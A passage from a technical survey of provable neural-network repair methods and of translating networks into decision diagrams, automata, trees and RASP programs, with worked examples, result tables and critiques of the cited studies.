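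A region in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images can have far too many corners to list, so step 2 avoids listing them. Multiplying each of the region's inequalities by a nonnegative number and adding the results gives a new inequality that also holds throughout the region. The program searches simultaneously for the correction and for multipliers that prove the requirement. It is still a linear program because the numbers in the region's inequalities are already known.

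Fu and Li's worked example contains an error. Their network takes two inputs between 0 and 1, its output must stay between 0 and 2, and its formula in the faulty region is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. Their correction, −x₁/2 − x₂/2, lowers the output at (1, 1) from 3 to 2, as intended, but it lowers the output at another corner of the region, (0.2, 0.4), from 0 to −0.3. Subtracting a third of the region's formula would keep the output within both limits.

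### What the patches preserved

Fu and Li compared REASSURE with the 2021 method on three networks, including HCAS, a simplified three-input relative of ACAS Xu, and a version of the image classifier AlexNet reduced to ten classes. Both methods repaired every listed fault. The table gives accuracy in percent for the largest repair of each network.

| Network | Faults repaired | Before repair | REASSURE | 2021 method |
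|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 256 | 100 images | 98.0 | 99.0 | 96.1 |
| HCAS, five hidden layers of 25 | 87 regions | 97.9 | 97.8 | 85.6 |
| AlexNet variant | 50 images | 83.1 | 81.3 | 68.9 |

The rise in accuracy on MNIST seems to come entirely from the images that were repaired. Fu and Li took the faulty images from the same 10,000 test images they used to measure accuracy, so correcting 100 of them adds exactly one percentage point. Repairing 10, 20 or 50 images also raised accuracy by exactly the amount those images contribute. Drawdown was practically zero, but the patches also barely generalized, because a similar faulty image usually lies in a different linear region.

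The comparison probably also overstates REASSURE's advantage. On MNIST, Fu and Li applied the 2021 method to the first hidden layer, although Sotoudeh and Thakur had found much lower drawdown when repairing the later layers of SqueezeNet. But on HCAS, Fu and Li also tried the last layer, where the method did worse, with an accuracy of 70.5 percent.

REASSURE took 2.5 seconds to repair the 87 HCAS regions, while the 2021 method took 26 seconds. All but 0.7 seconds of that was spent listing the regions' corners, using software that Fu and Li had to add themselves. A separate tool had found the faulty regions beforehand.

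Patches also add parameters. On HCAS, each region needed 66 new parameters on average, so repairing 87 regions adds about 5,700 to a network of roughly 3,000. A decoupled network adds about 3,000 however many regions the engineer repairs. For AlexNet, Fu and Li attached the patch to a late hidden layer, but it still added 500,000 parameters on average. A patch attached there is local only in the space of features that the layer receives, so it can affect any image with similar features.

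The REASSURE paper's title calls the method sound and complete, meaning that every repair it returns is correct and that it always finds one. Tao and Thakur, who work on competing methods, write that their group has since shown REASSURE to be neither. One weakness is that the formula fades the patch near the edge of a region by reducing every output's correction by the same amount, not in the same proportion. Suppose the outputs must satisfy y₁ ≥ 2y₂, the original outputs at the edge are (0, 0), and the correction there is (−2, −1). Both the original and the fully corrected outputs meet the requirement, but partway through the fade the correction is (−1, 0), which gives outputs that violate it. A steeper support function narrows the strip where this happens but doesn't remove it.

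### Repair without a second copy of the weights

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) kept the linear program but dropped the decoupled network. Its tool, APRNN, adds conditions that fix the state of every relevant neuron at each listed input. A neuron's new total at an input must be non-negative if the neuron is on there and negative if it is off. With the states fixed, the output and these totals are affine functions of one layer's weights.

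The repair may also change the biases in that layer and in all later ones. Biases are only added to each neuron's weighted sum, so changing them never creates a product of two unknowns.

Tao and colleagues illustrate this with the network

0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(0.5x) − 0.5.

The output must lie between −0.1 and 0.1 at x = −1.5 and at x = −0.5, but it is 0.25 at the first point and −0.25 at the second. Only the first neuron is on at these inputs. If its weight becomes w and the output bias becomes c, the two outputs are −0.75w + c and −0.25w + c. They may differ by at most 0.2, so w can't be below −0.4. With w = −0.4 and c = −0.2, the outputs are 0.1 and −0.1, and all three neurons keep their states at both points. As a side effect, the new bias raises the output by 0.3 for every positive input.

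For a whole polytope, the conditions require each neuron to have the same state at every corner. The repaired network is then affine on the polytope, so checking the corners is enough, without listing the original network's regions. This requirement is stricter than the specification, because a network with several regions on the polytope might also meet the specification, so a repair may exist even if the program finds no solution.

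But APRNN can make some repairs that the 2021 method can't, because it can move switching points. The decoupled three-neuron network in the previous section could not keep its output between −0.75 and −0.4 for inputs from 0.5 to 1.5. In the ordinary network, raising the first neuron's bias by 0.5 makes the output −0.5 on the whole interval.

Tao and colleagues report that in their own experiments on MNIST, ImageNet and ACAS Xu networks, APRNN was more efficient, scaled further and generalized better than both the 2021 method and REASSURE. The networks included VGG19 and ResNet152, two large image classifiers. APRNN still needs a list of the polytope's corners, so it can't handle a box around an MNIST image.

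### Bounds that depend on the new weights

*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) replaced the corners with bounds. Its method, PREPARED, computes a lower and an upper bound on every neuron for all inputs in a box, then requires the bounds on the outputs to lie within the permitted set. Verifiers such as DeepPoly also compute bounds, but for fixed weights. In a repair the weights are unknown, so the bounds have to be formulas in terms of the weights.

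Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 2, and w is an unknown weight. The largest value of w·x is 2w if w is positive and −w if w is negative. The linear program covers both cases by introducing an unknown v with the conditions v ≥ 2w and v ≥ −w, which make v an upper bound on w·x for any w. A lower bound works the same way with the inequalities reversed.

The upper bound on a ReLU neuron's output must be at least zero and at least the upper bound on its total. These two conditions are exact, but the lower bound is less precise. The method computes it by multiplying the lower bound on the total by a fixed number between 0 and 1, and the ReLU's output never falls below the result. In the layers after the first one it changes, the method adjusts only the biases, because the product of an unknown weight and an unknown bound is not linear.

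A box with 784 dimensions needs only 784 pairs of bounds, and the linear program grows polynomially with the size of the network. For very large networks, the method changes only the last few layers, so the linear program includes only those layers.

The price is that the bounds ignore how neurons depend on each other. A small network in Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, shows how much this can matter:

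y = 1 − 0.1·ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) − 0.1·ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂),

where x₁ lies between 0 and 8 and x₂ between −1 and 1. Each neuron's output can reach 14, so the lower bound on y is 1 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.8. But one neuron reaches 14 only when x₂ = 1 and the other only when x₂ = −1. The true minimum is −0.6. If y must not be negative and only the output bias may change, adding 0.6 to it would be enough, whereas these bounds require adding 1.8. The larger repair is correct but changes the network three times as much as necessary.

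### Results with parametric bounds

Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on problems from the 2022 verification competition. They found no efficient earlier method for the general task, so they built the competing methods themselves. Each repeatedly edits the network and runs a verifier until the verifier confirms that the network meets the requirement. One uses APRNN for the edits, and another uses DL2, which turns a logical requirement into a training penalty.

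| Task | Time limit | PREPARED | DL2 with verifier | APRNN with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet one violated requirement | 10 minutes | 423 of 423 | 185 | 117 |
| Meet all of a network's requirements | 1 hour | 62 of 66 | 45 | 48 |

PREPARED took at most 45 seconds for each requirement. However, the competition supplies no data for measuring accuracy, so the results do not show how much the repairs reduced it.

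A second experiment did measure the damage. It used a 17.2-million-parameter CIFAR-10 image classifier that was right on 79.2 percent of the test images. The specification listed 50 misclassified foggy images and required the correct class for every image whose pixel values were each within 0.5/255 of those in a listed image. The fourth column gives the number of correct answers on 200 variants of the listed images with other levels of corruption. SABR and STAPS are training methods that use bounds to make networks robust.

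| Method | Areas proven correct | Accuracy after repair, % | Variants correct, of 200 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREPARED | 50 | 75.3 | 189 | 88 |
| DL2 with verifier | 50 | 73.6 | 197 | 4,780 |
| SABR with verifier | 50 | 57.1 | 200 | 38 |
| STAPS with verifier | 50 | 57.4 | 197 | 15 |
| APRNN | 5 | 79.0 | 113 | 20 |

PREPARED had the lowest drawdown of the methods that met the whole specification, at 4.0 points. On a larger TinyImageNet network (51.9 million parameters), it again met the whole specification, with a drawdown of 0.7 points compared with at least 8 for SABR and STAPS. But it classified only 149 of the 200 variants correctly, while SABR and STAPS each classified at least 191 correctly. As with REASSURE, the repair that changed the network's behavior least also generalized least to similar images.

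The areas in the specification are very small. Image files usually store brightness in steps of 1/255, so a box that extends 0.5/255 in each direction contains no other image that such a file could store. The TinyImageNet boxes were twice as wide, so they covered changes of one brightness step per value.

Tao and Thakur also trained a network to simulate the flow of rock in the Earth's mantle while conserving mass. After ordinary training, the network's predictions violated conservation by about 10⁻⁵. PREPARED reduced this violation to about 10⁻¹², the same as in the reference data, but raised the relative error of the predictions from 0.26 to 0.50 percent.

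### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention layers to relate them. Attention is not piecewise-linear, so these networks have no linear regions to list. Nawas, Tao and Thakur avoid this problem in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* by changing only the last layer, which a linear program can repair even without decoupling.

The standard linear program for this repair ran out of memory with more than 700 images, because it treats every weight in the last layer as an unknown. Nawas and colleagues shrank it by changing only the weights of classes that appear as correct labels in the specification. The correct class must score higher than the other changed classes and higher than the highest score any class had before the repair. The remaining classes keep their old scores, so the correct class scores higher than they do too.

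The shortcut can miss repairs. Suppose an image of a fox scores 9 for "sea lion" and 7 for "fox", and both classes appear in the specification. The standard program could lower "sea lion" to 6 and leave "fox" at 7, but the smaller program has to raise "fox" above 9.

The method, called PRoViT, repaired a transformer for 2,000 images in 24 minutes, with a drawdown of 0.12 percent. Fine-tuning only the last layer generalized better than fine-tuning the whole network, gaining up to 54.3 points on similar images compared with 36.2. A combined version therefore starts with one round of fine-tuning and uses the linear program for the images the network still misclassifies. Nawas and colleagues found that repairing the last layer of ResNet152 and VGG19 did not work well, so PRoViT's success seems to depend on the features that transformers compute.

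The guarantee covers only the listed images, not the inputs around them. It is also less valuable than a guarantee for an area, because anyone can check a finite list by running the repaired network on it. Nawas and colleagues count fine-tuning as a provable repair if it continues until the network gets every listed image right. The linear program adds a systematic way to find such a repair.

### Fairness for everyone similar to a listed person

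ProF, published by Ma and colleagues in May 2026, uses bounds for a different kind of requirement. A network that makes yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to give them credit, should give the same answer to people who differ only in a protected attribute such as gender. For each person on a list, ProF considers every input that differs from that person's in the protected attributes and, if the engineer wishes, slightly in the others. It then works in two stages.

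1. Compute bounds on the features that the last layer receives for all these inputs, and use gradient descent to narrow the bounds. A small sample of training data helps to preserve accuracy.
2. Change the last layer so that all inputs in the set get the same decision. This is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, presumably to choose between "all yes" and "all no".

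Only the second stage provides a guarantee. It uses formulas for the features instead of fixed ranges, which avoids impossible combinations such as the two neurons both reaching 14. Mixed-integer programs can take exponential time, unlike the linear programs the other methods use.

Ma and colleagues report that ProF removed 95.9 percent of the unfairness on the full datasets and 93.2 percent on the whole input space, averaged over four datasets. The best earlier method in their comparison reached 71.4 and 72.7 percent. These figures were measured rather than proved, and the guarantee holds only for the sets around the listed people.

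### What remains of the guarantee

With exact regions, a repair meets the specification if and only if it passes at every key point. With bounds or fixed neuron states, passing the checks is sufficient but not necessary. A solution is still correct for infinitely many inputs, apart from rounding errors in the solver, but a failed search does not prove that no repair exists.

| Method | Guarantee covers | Meaning of a failed search |
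|---|---|---|
| 2021 linear program | listed points, or lines and polygons | no repair exists in that layer of the decoupled network |
| APRNN | listed points, or polytopes with few corners | a repair may still exist |
| PREPARED | boxes and other polytopes in many dimensions | a repair may still exist |
| PRoViT | listed images | a repair may still exist |
| ProF | all inputs similar to the listed people | a repair may still exist |

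The repair also may not be the smallest possible, because the solver finds the smallest change that satisfies conditions stricter than the repair requires. Looser bounds tend to produce larger changes, which can mean more drawdown.

In return, the specification can let all of a network's inputs vary at once. A method based on bounds can take a five-dimensional set of ACAS Xu encounters, while the 2021 method could repair the network on ten two-dimensional slices. The networks can also be far larger. The TinyImageNet network has 51.9 million parameters, compared with 0.7 million for SqueezeNet, the largest network in the 2021 experiments.

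Each area also shrinks. The ACAS Xu polygons stretched across large parts of the map, while the image boxes were between half and one brightness step deep. Bounds loosen as a box grows, just as DeepPoly's did on whole slices. An engineer can divide a large box into small ones and add conditions for each, but the number of small boxes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Exact regions therefore remain better for repairing a large area in two dimensions, while bounds are better for repairing a small area in thousands of dimensions.

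Keeping the architecture also lets an engineer check the repaired network with an ordinary verifier that was not used in the repair.

### Repairs that only pass tests

Another group of methods searches for a change to the network that works well on test data. These methods can handle almost any measurable requirement and any activation function, but they don't guarantee that the repair works on inputs outside the tests.

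*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SHARPEN, a method that first looks for the neurons responsible for a fault. It uses approximate Shapley values, which measure a component's contribution to an output by averaging the effect of adding it to different combinations of the others. To remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the network choose an attacker's class, SHARPEN compares these values in the faulty network with those in a clean one. It ranks the layers by the difference, then ranks the neurons in the layers that differ most.

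An evolutionary search then changes the selected neurons. It draws random candidates, keeps the best, and uses them to adjust how it draws the next ones, accounting for which changes work well together. A repair counts as successful if the failure rate falls below a chosen threshold and the loss of accuracy stays within a set limit, so some known failures can remain. On the researchers' combined score for repair and accuracy, SHARPEN beat the best competitors by up to 10.6 percent for backdoors, 5.8 percent for adversarial examples and 11.8 percent for unfairness, usually with an accuracy loss below 2 percent. The need for a clean network seriously limits the method for backdoors, because an engineer who has a clean network could often use it instead of repairing the other one.

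*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) leaves the weights unchanged. It records each run of the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as edges, and trains a second network to tell the graphs of normal inputs from those of adversarial examples. The nodes and edges that matter most for this distinction become candidates for repair, by switching them off or modifying their values. Changing one layer improved accuracy on adversarial examples by 55 percent on average, and in some cases switching off a single neuron improved it by 20 percent. These tests use adversarial examples from particular attacks, so other attacks might still succeed against the repaired network.

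*VeRe* (2024) combines the two approaches. It uses linear bounds like those in verifiers to estimate which neurons matter most for the repair, then optimizes their weights. The symbolic calculation guides the search, which is a much weaker role than proving the result.

### Language models

Provable repair has been applied to language models only in a limited way. Tao and Thakur used PREPARED to repair a 12-layer BERT transformer that classifies sentences as positive or negative. The specification required the classification to stay correct when the numbers encoding a sentence changed by at most 0.0001. A verifier could confirm this for 60 of 66 sentences before the repair and for all 66 afterwards. The repair took 16 minutes and lowered accuracy from 84.1 to 83.5 percent. APRNN took six seconds, but the verifier could confirm only one more sentence than before the repair, and after DL2 it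 could confirm fewer.

*Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) presents ProGrad, a method that changes a network's weights to enforce constraints on its gradients instead of its outputs. Tao and Thakur applied it to much larger models, constraining the integrated gradients of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 large language models. Such a constraint could, for example, limit how much a particular word contributes to a prediction, but it doesn't guarantee that the prediction is right.

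For chatbots, writing the specification may be harder than solving for the repair. All the provable methods need a precise set of inputs and a precise condition on the outputs or gradients. "Never give harmful advice" lacks that form, unlike "advise a right turn when the intruder is in this polygon." Tao and Thakur (2024) name this as a limitation of PREPARED and point to research on simpler substitute specifications and on learning specifications from data.

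## Other symbolic forms: decision diagrams, automata, trees and programs

A list of linear regions matches the network at every input on its slice, but a single ACAS Xu map has more than 30,000 formulas behind it, too many for a person to read. Other researchers have translated networks into decision diagrams, logic circuits, automata, trees and programs. These forms differ in whether they always give the same output as the network and in whether a person can follow them. If a form's output sometimes differs from the network's, a proof about the form may not hold for the network. A form that nobody can follow does little to explain the network.

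### Affine decision structures

Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, arrange the linear regions as a decision tree, which they call a typed affine decision structure. Each inner node tests an affine inequality, such as x ≥ 1, and each leaf holds an affine function. For a given input, the tests lead to one leaf, whose function gives the output.

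To build one, a program runs the network on a symbol x instead of a number. It keeps a formula for the current layer's values and a list of conditions on x. At each ReLU neuron, the program splits into two branches. One adds the condition that the neuron's total is at least zero and keeps the total. The other adds the opposite condition and replaces the total with zero. After the last layer, every branch ends in a leaf.

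The three-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) gives eight branches, but some are impossible. No input satisfies both x ≥ 1 and x < 0, for example. After removing these branches and every test that makes no difference to the output, two tests are enough:

- If x ≥ 1, the output is −1.
- Otherwise, if x ≥ 0, the output is −x.
- Otherwise, the output is x.

The program also merges identical subtrees, so the result may have fewer nodes than a full tree. It stores inequalities instead of corners, so it works in any number of dimensions but needs a solver to find impossible branches. The structure can be exponentially larger than the network, and Schlüter and colleagues describe the translation as accepting this larger size in exchange for transparency.

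### Subtracting one network from another

Decision structures also support arithmetic. To subtract one from another, a program attaches a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first and subtracts the formulas. The result is zero everywhere exactly when the two networks compute the same function. If they don't, it gives every place where they differ and by how much. To ignore differences up to a tolerance ε, one replaces the difference d with

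ReLU(d − ε) + ReLU(−d − ε),

which is zero wherever d lies between −ε and ε.

Schlüter and colleagues used this to compare two networks trained on the same small task. The output had to be close to 0 at the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) and close to 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), but could take any value elsewhere in the square. The networks differed by more than 0.3 in only eight regions, all near the centre, far from the four specified points. When the outputs were converted to yes-or-no answers with a threshold of 0.5, the networks agreed in the centre and disagreed mostly along the boundaries between the two answers.

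This task has a simple solution, |x − y|, which needs one test and two formulas. The trained networks were much larger than a hand-built network for |x − y| because training failed on substantially smaller ones. Schlüter and colleagues suspect that much of the size of such structures comes from noise left by training.

The method becomes difficult to use on images. *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues, 2023) applied it to MNIST networks with five layers of ten neurons. To keep the structures small, the study first compressed the images with principal component analysis, which describes each image by its position along the few directions in which the images vary most. With two numbers per image, the structure for the region around one test image had 51 nodes. With six numbers, the structure for another image had about 4,600.

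Compression also reduced accuracy, from 91 percent on full images to 74 percent with six numbers and 46 percent with two. Roughly a tenth of the original 784 numbers would be enough for 90 percent accuracy, but the structure would be far too large at this rate of growth.

The two-number network correctly classified an image of a nine, but the structure listed every nearby point where the answer changed. One of these points gave an almost identical image that the network classified as a five. An ordinary verifier would have stopped after finding one such image. This network misclassified more than half of the test images, so the fault is unsurprising.

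A proof in the compressed space can cover the original pixels if the compression step becomes part of the network. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by at most ε changes each compressed number by at most about 20ε. A proof for all compressed points within 0.3 therefore covers every change of up to 0.015 per pixel. But a counterexample within 0.3 may require changing some pixels by more than 0.015.

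### Counting with a compiled neuron

Some networks can be translated exactly into logic. Suppose all inputs are 0 or 1 and every neuron has a step activation, which outputs 1 if its total input is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Every signal in the network is then 0 or 1, so the network computes a Boolean function, as *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) points out.

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, illustrate the translation with a neuron that outputs 1 when

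1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52.

An ordered binary decision diagram tests the inputs in a fixed order and merges identical parts. With the order A, B, C, this neuron gives the following results.

| A | B | Output | Share of C values that give 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 if C = 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 if C = 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two middle rows share a single node for C. To count the inputs with output 1, we work upwards from C, where half the inputs give 1. If A = 0, the fraction is the average of 0 and 1/2, or 1/4. If A = 1, it is the average of 1/2 and 1, or 3/4. The average of these is 1/2, so four of the eight inputs give 1. The paths that end in 1 show that these are (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1).

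With three binary inputs, one could try all eight combinations. A black-and-white image of 256 pixels has 2²⁵⁶ possible versions, which is too many to try, but a diagram with a few thousand nodes still needs only a few thousand averages.

The same technique can measure an input's robustness, which Shi and colleagues define as the smallest number of bits one has to flip to change the output. They start with all inputs that give 1 and keep those that still give 1 after any single flip. In the example, only (1, 1, 0) remains, so its robustness is at least 2, while the other three inputs that give 1 have robustness 1. Repeating the step finds the inputs that still give 1 after any two flips, then three, and so on. The inputs that give 0 are handled the same way, and the average robustness over all eight inputs is 1.25.

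### From one neuron to a network

To translate a whole network, Shi and colleagues compile each neuron and connect the results as in the network. The resulting circuit is correct but doesn't allow fast counting. Two neurons may share inputs, and then multiplying the fractions of cases in which each outputs 1 doesn't generally give the fraction in which both do. They therefore combine the circuit gate by gate into a sentential decision diagram, which is similar to an ordered diagram but more compact, and still allows fast counting. This step can take exponential time.

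Compiling even one neuron into a decision diagram is NP-hard, and the diagram for n inputs may have on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes. If the weights and threshold are integers, the size grows only with n times the sum of their absolute values. Rounding the weights to a few digits therefore makes it possible to compile neurons with hundreds of inputs instead of dozens, but the diagram is exact only for the rounded neuron. A single neuron trained to tell zeros from ones in 256-pixel images reached about 97.8 percent accuracy with one digit of precision and 98.6 percent with two. With five digits, all ten runs ran out of memory.

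### Three pixels that settle the answer

The exact version of this method exposed a weakness in a network that did very well on test data. Shi and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to tell handwritten zeros from ones with 98.74 percent accuracy. They replaced its smooth activations with step functions and compiled it into a diagram with 5,900 nodes.

For one image of a zero, Shi and colleagues then computed the smallest set of pixels that determines the network's classification. If three particular pixels are white, the network outputs "zero" whatever the other 253 pixels show. They filled in the other pixels to draw a one, and the network still classified the image as a zero. They also produced the opposite error and found similar faults for other pairs of digits.

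They also compared two networks that distinguish ones from twos. These had the same architecture but started training from different random weights.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the diagram | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average robustness, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Greatest robustness | 27 | 13 |

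The two networks have similar accuracy, but changing the first network's answer takes, on average, over three times as many flipped pixels as changing the second's. This average covers all possible images, nearly all of which are random patterns of dots. On real test images the ratio is only 1.7, so the first network is still more robust, but its advantage is smaller in practice.

### Automata learned from recurrent networks

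A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its state after each symbol. The state is a list of numbers that can take a practically unlimited number of values. A finite automaton also reads symbols and changes state, but it has only finitely many states. If it has few states, a person can draw the whole automaton on a page.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, extract automata from networks that accept or reject strings. They use L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton from two kinds of information: whether a particular string is accepted, and a counterexample whenever the proposed automaton is wrong. Running the network on a string shows whether it is accepted. Counterexamples are harder to find because there are infinitely many strings to compare, so Weiss and colleagues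 approximate this step.

1. Divide the network's states into groups, starting with a single group, and treat the groups as the states of a second automaton.
2. Look for a string on which this automaton and the one from L* disagree.
3. Run the network on that string. If the L* automaton is wrong, return the string to L* as a counterexample. If the grouping is wrong, split a group.
4. Repeat until the two automata agree or time runs out.

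Even if the automata agree, both may differ from the network. In one run, they agreed too early, and the resulting two-state automaton matched the network poorly.

The method usually worked well on simple languages. Weiss and colleagues trained nine networks on random languages that a ten-state automaton can recognize. They extracted an automaton from each network within 30 seconds. On average, the automata agreed with the networks on at least 99.8 percent of random strings, even strings of 1,000 symbols. Eight of the nine automata had ten or eleven states, and the other had 155. An older method, which divides each number in the network's state into equal intervals, often produced more than 60,000 states and did not finish in 1,000 seconds.

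The more revealing result came from a network that had learned to recognize simple email addresses, for which the extraction failed. The network made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the comparison showed that it accepted "25.net", "2hs.net" and "5x.nem", none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds. The last automaton proposed before time ran out had 134 states and did little better than guessing on the training strings, so it was useless as a description of the network. The network's errors were still real, because the program had run the network on each string.

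A network trained on balanced brackets had a similar fault. It classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly but accepted a string with unbalanced brackets.

### Decision trees that replace a controller

An extracted form can replace a network instead of describing it. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) train a decision tree to imitate a network that plays a game or controls a machine. The tree then makes the decisions, so proofs about the tree apply to the controller in use.

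A small mistake can lead the tree into situations that the network never reached, so training it only on the network's own runs is not enough. The method, VIPER, therefore lets the tree play, labels each situation it reaches with the network's choice, adds these examples to the training data and trains a new tree. It also repeats examples according to how much worse the worst action would be than the network's choice, so an example where all actions are equally good has no weight. Bastani and colleagues report that the resulting trees are about a tenth the size of those from an earlier method without this weighting. Trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes achieved perfect scores in the video game Pong, in a simpler version of it, and in balancing a pole on a cart. The Pong tree received the positions of the ball and paddles as numbers, not the pixels on the screen.

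In the simpler Pong, a wall replaces the opponent and the paddle only has to keep the ball in play. The tree and the ball's motion are both piecewise affine, so a solver can check them together. The field is 20 units high and the ball's vertical speed is at least 1, so the ball takes at most 40 steps to go down and come back up. Bastani and colleagues set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the tree never loses, because the same argument applies after every return.

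The solver found a starting position from which the tree missed the ball, a fault that the perfect scores had not revealed. Bastani and colleagues fixed it by making the paddle slightly longer, and the solver then proved that the tree never loses. The designer of a real machine might not be able to change the environment like this, and would have to retrain or edit the tree instead.

The proof that the pole on a cart stays up covers only ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics.

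A tree of this size is easier to verify than a network but not necessarily easy to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a person can always trace the tests behind a VIPER tree's decision, but could not work through a deep tree unaided to explain its choices.

### Programs recovered from small networks

A short program can be much easier to read than a large tree. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) translate recurrent networks into Python. Their method, MIPS, first turns the network's states into whole numbers, which gives a finite-state machine. It then searches for a logical or arithmetic formula that reproduces the machine's behaviour. Of 62 algorithmic tasks that a recurrent network can learn, MIPS solved 32, including 13 that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, did not. GPT-4 solved 30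 by writing code directly. Little can be inferred about current language models from this comparison, but the MIPS results show that a program can be extracted from a network's weights without any human-written code to learn from.

Transformers need a different language, since they process all positions in a sequence at once. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. Its basic values include "tokens", the symbols in the input, and "indices", their positions. For instance, a program to reverse a string would make each position select the position equally far from the other end and copy its symbol.

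*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) recovers such programs from trained transformers in two steps. The first rewrites the network's computation in a dialect called D-RASP, with intermediate values expressed in terms of tokens and positions. This translation matches the network by construction but can be long. The second step prunes and simplifies it, often leaving a short program that implements the same algorithm. Because pruning removes parts of the computation, the short program has to be checked against the network.

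The experiments used small models trained on formal problems. They support the conjecture that some transformers can handle longer inputs than those they were trained on because they implement a short RASP program. Networks that generalize well may therefore be the ones with a short program to find. No small automaton captured the behaviour of the email network, which suggests that networks that generalize badly could be harder to describe.

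Researchers can also test extraction methods on transformers built from known programs. A compiler by Lindner and co-authors (2023) turns any RASP program into a transformer, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) mentions two collections of 121 and 86 programs for such tests. But compiled transformers often have more layers than necessary, and their attention makes all-or-nothing selections instead of weighted blends. A method that recovers the right program from a compiled transformer may therefore still fail on a trained one, although some researchers convert the compiled networks into ones with more realistic weights.

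### When a proof about the description holds for the network

A short program is easier to understand than thousands of affine formulas, but a proof about the program doesn't automatically apply to the network. A result about the program can imply one about the network if their outputs differ by at most a known ε on some set of inputs. For example, if the program's output stays below c − ε on that set, the network's output stays below c. If the outputs are class scores, the network chooses the same class as the program wherever the program's highest score exceeds its second highest by more than 2ε.

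A safety proof has to cover the worst input, so agreement on test data can't replace this bound, even when the test score is perfect, as it was for the email network.

Subtracting one decision structure from another can provide the bound. A decision tree is a simple affine decision structure, so a program could subtract it from a small ReLU controller and list every input on which they disagree. Verifiers that bound and split, such as α,β-CROWN, might check the difference without listing all the regions. Both methods still require analysing the original network exactly or with guaranteed bounds, which a short description seemed to make unnecessary.

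Supporters of exact forms can reply that people don't have to read the form, only the answers computed from it. Nobody would read a diagram with 5,900 nodes, but anyone can understand that three white pixels are enough to determine the output. That explanation is short and exact, and so is a coloured map of advisories. But each answers only one question, which someone must think to ask, whereas a readable program can reveal a rule that nobody suspected.

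How far a description can be both short and exact depends on the network. A short description can match a simple function everywhere, but if training has left thousands of small irregularities, any short description must be wrong in some places. As a compromise, Schlüter and colleagues propose simplifying an exact structure while tracking the error, which would give a shorter description with a known ε. They acknowledge that one must first build the full structure, which may already be too large.

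The exact forms are therefore safer for proofs, and an extracted form is most useful as a replacement for the network or as a source of test inputs.

### Carrying an edit back into the network

An engineer who finds a fault in a readable form may want to correct it there and transfer the correction to the network. Repair through linear regions does this by solving for new weights, but most other forms have no direct way to turn a correction into changes to the network's weights.

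Changing a leaf of an affine decision structure usually makes the function discontinuous. If the three-neuron network's output for x ≥ 1 changes from −1 to −0.8, the function jumps at x = 1, so no ReLU network can compute it. If the edited function is continuous, some ReLU network computes it, but that network may have different layers and weights. The engineer could also run the edited structure directly instead of a network.

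An edited logic circuit may also not fit the original network's architecture. Suppose the neuron with inputs A, B and C should output 0 instead of 1 when A = B = 1 and C = 0, with everything else unchanged. No choice of weights and threshold achieves this. With C = 0, the output must be 0 when A and B are both 0, so the threshold T must be positive. The output must be 1 when only A or only B is 1, so the weights of A and B must each be at least T. Their sum is then at least 2T, which is more than T, so the neuron also outputs 1 when both are 1. The edit therefore requires extra neurons. Any edited circuit can be converted to a network this way, because a single step neuron can compute "and", "or" or "not".

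With automata, the practical way to patch the network is to correct the labels of the misclassified strings and retrain the network on them, but this guarantees nothing about other strings. If a decision tree has replaced the network, edits to the tree don't have to be transferred back to a network, and the solver can check the tree again after each edit.

RASP programs have a compiler, so an engineer can edit the program and compile it into a new transformer. This transformer shares no weights with the trained one and may lack any behaviour that the program left out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* also describes an approach from 2023 that restricts training to weights that correspond to a valid RASP program. The network then matches its program from the start, and an edit that stays within the same restrictions is another setting of the weights.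 But the restrictions have to be in place before training, so this approach can't be used on a network that already exists.
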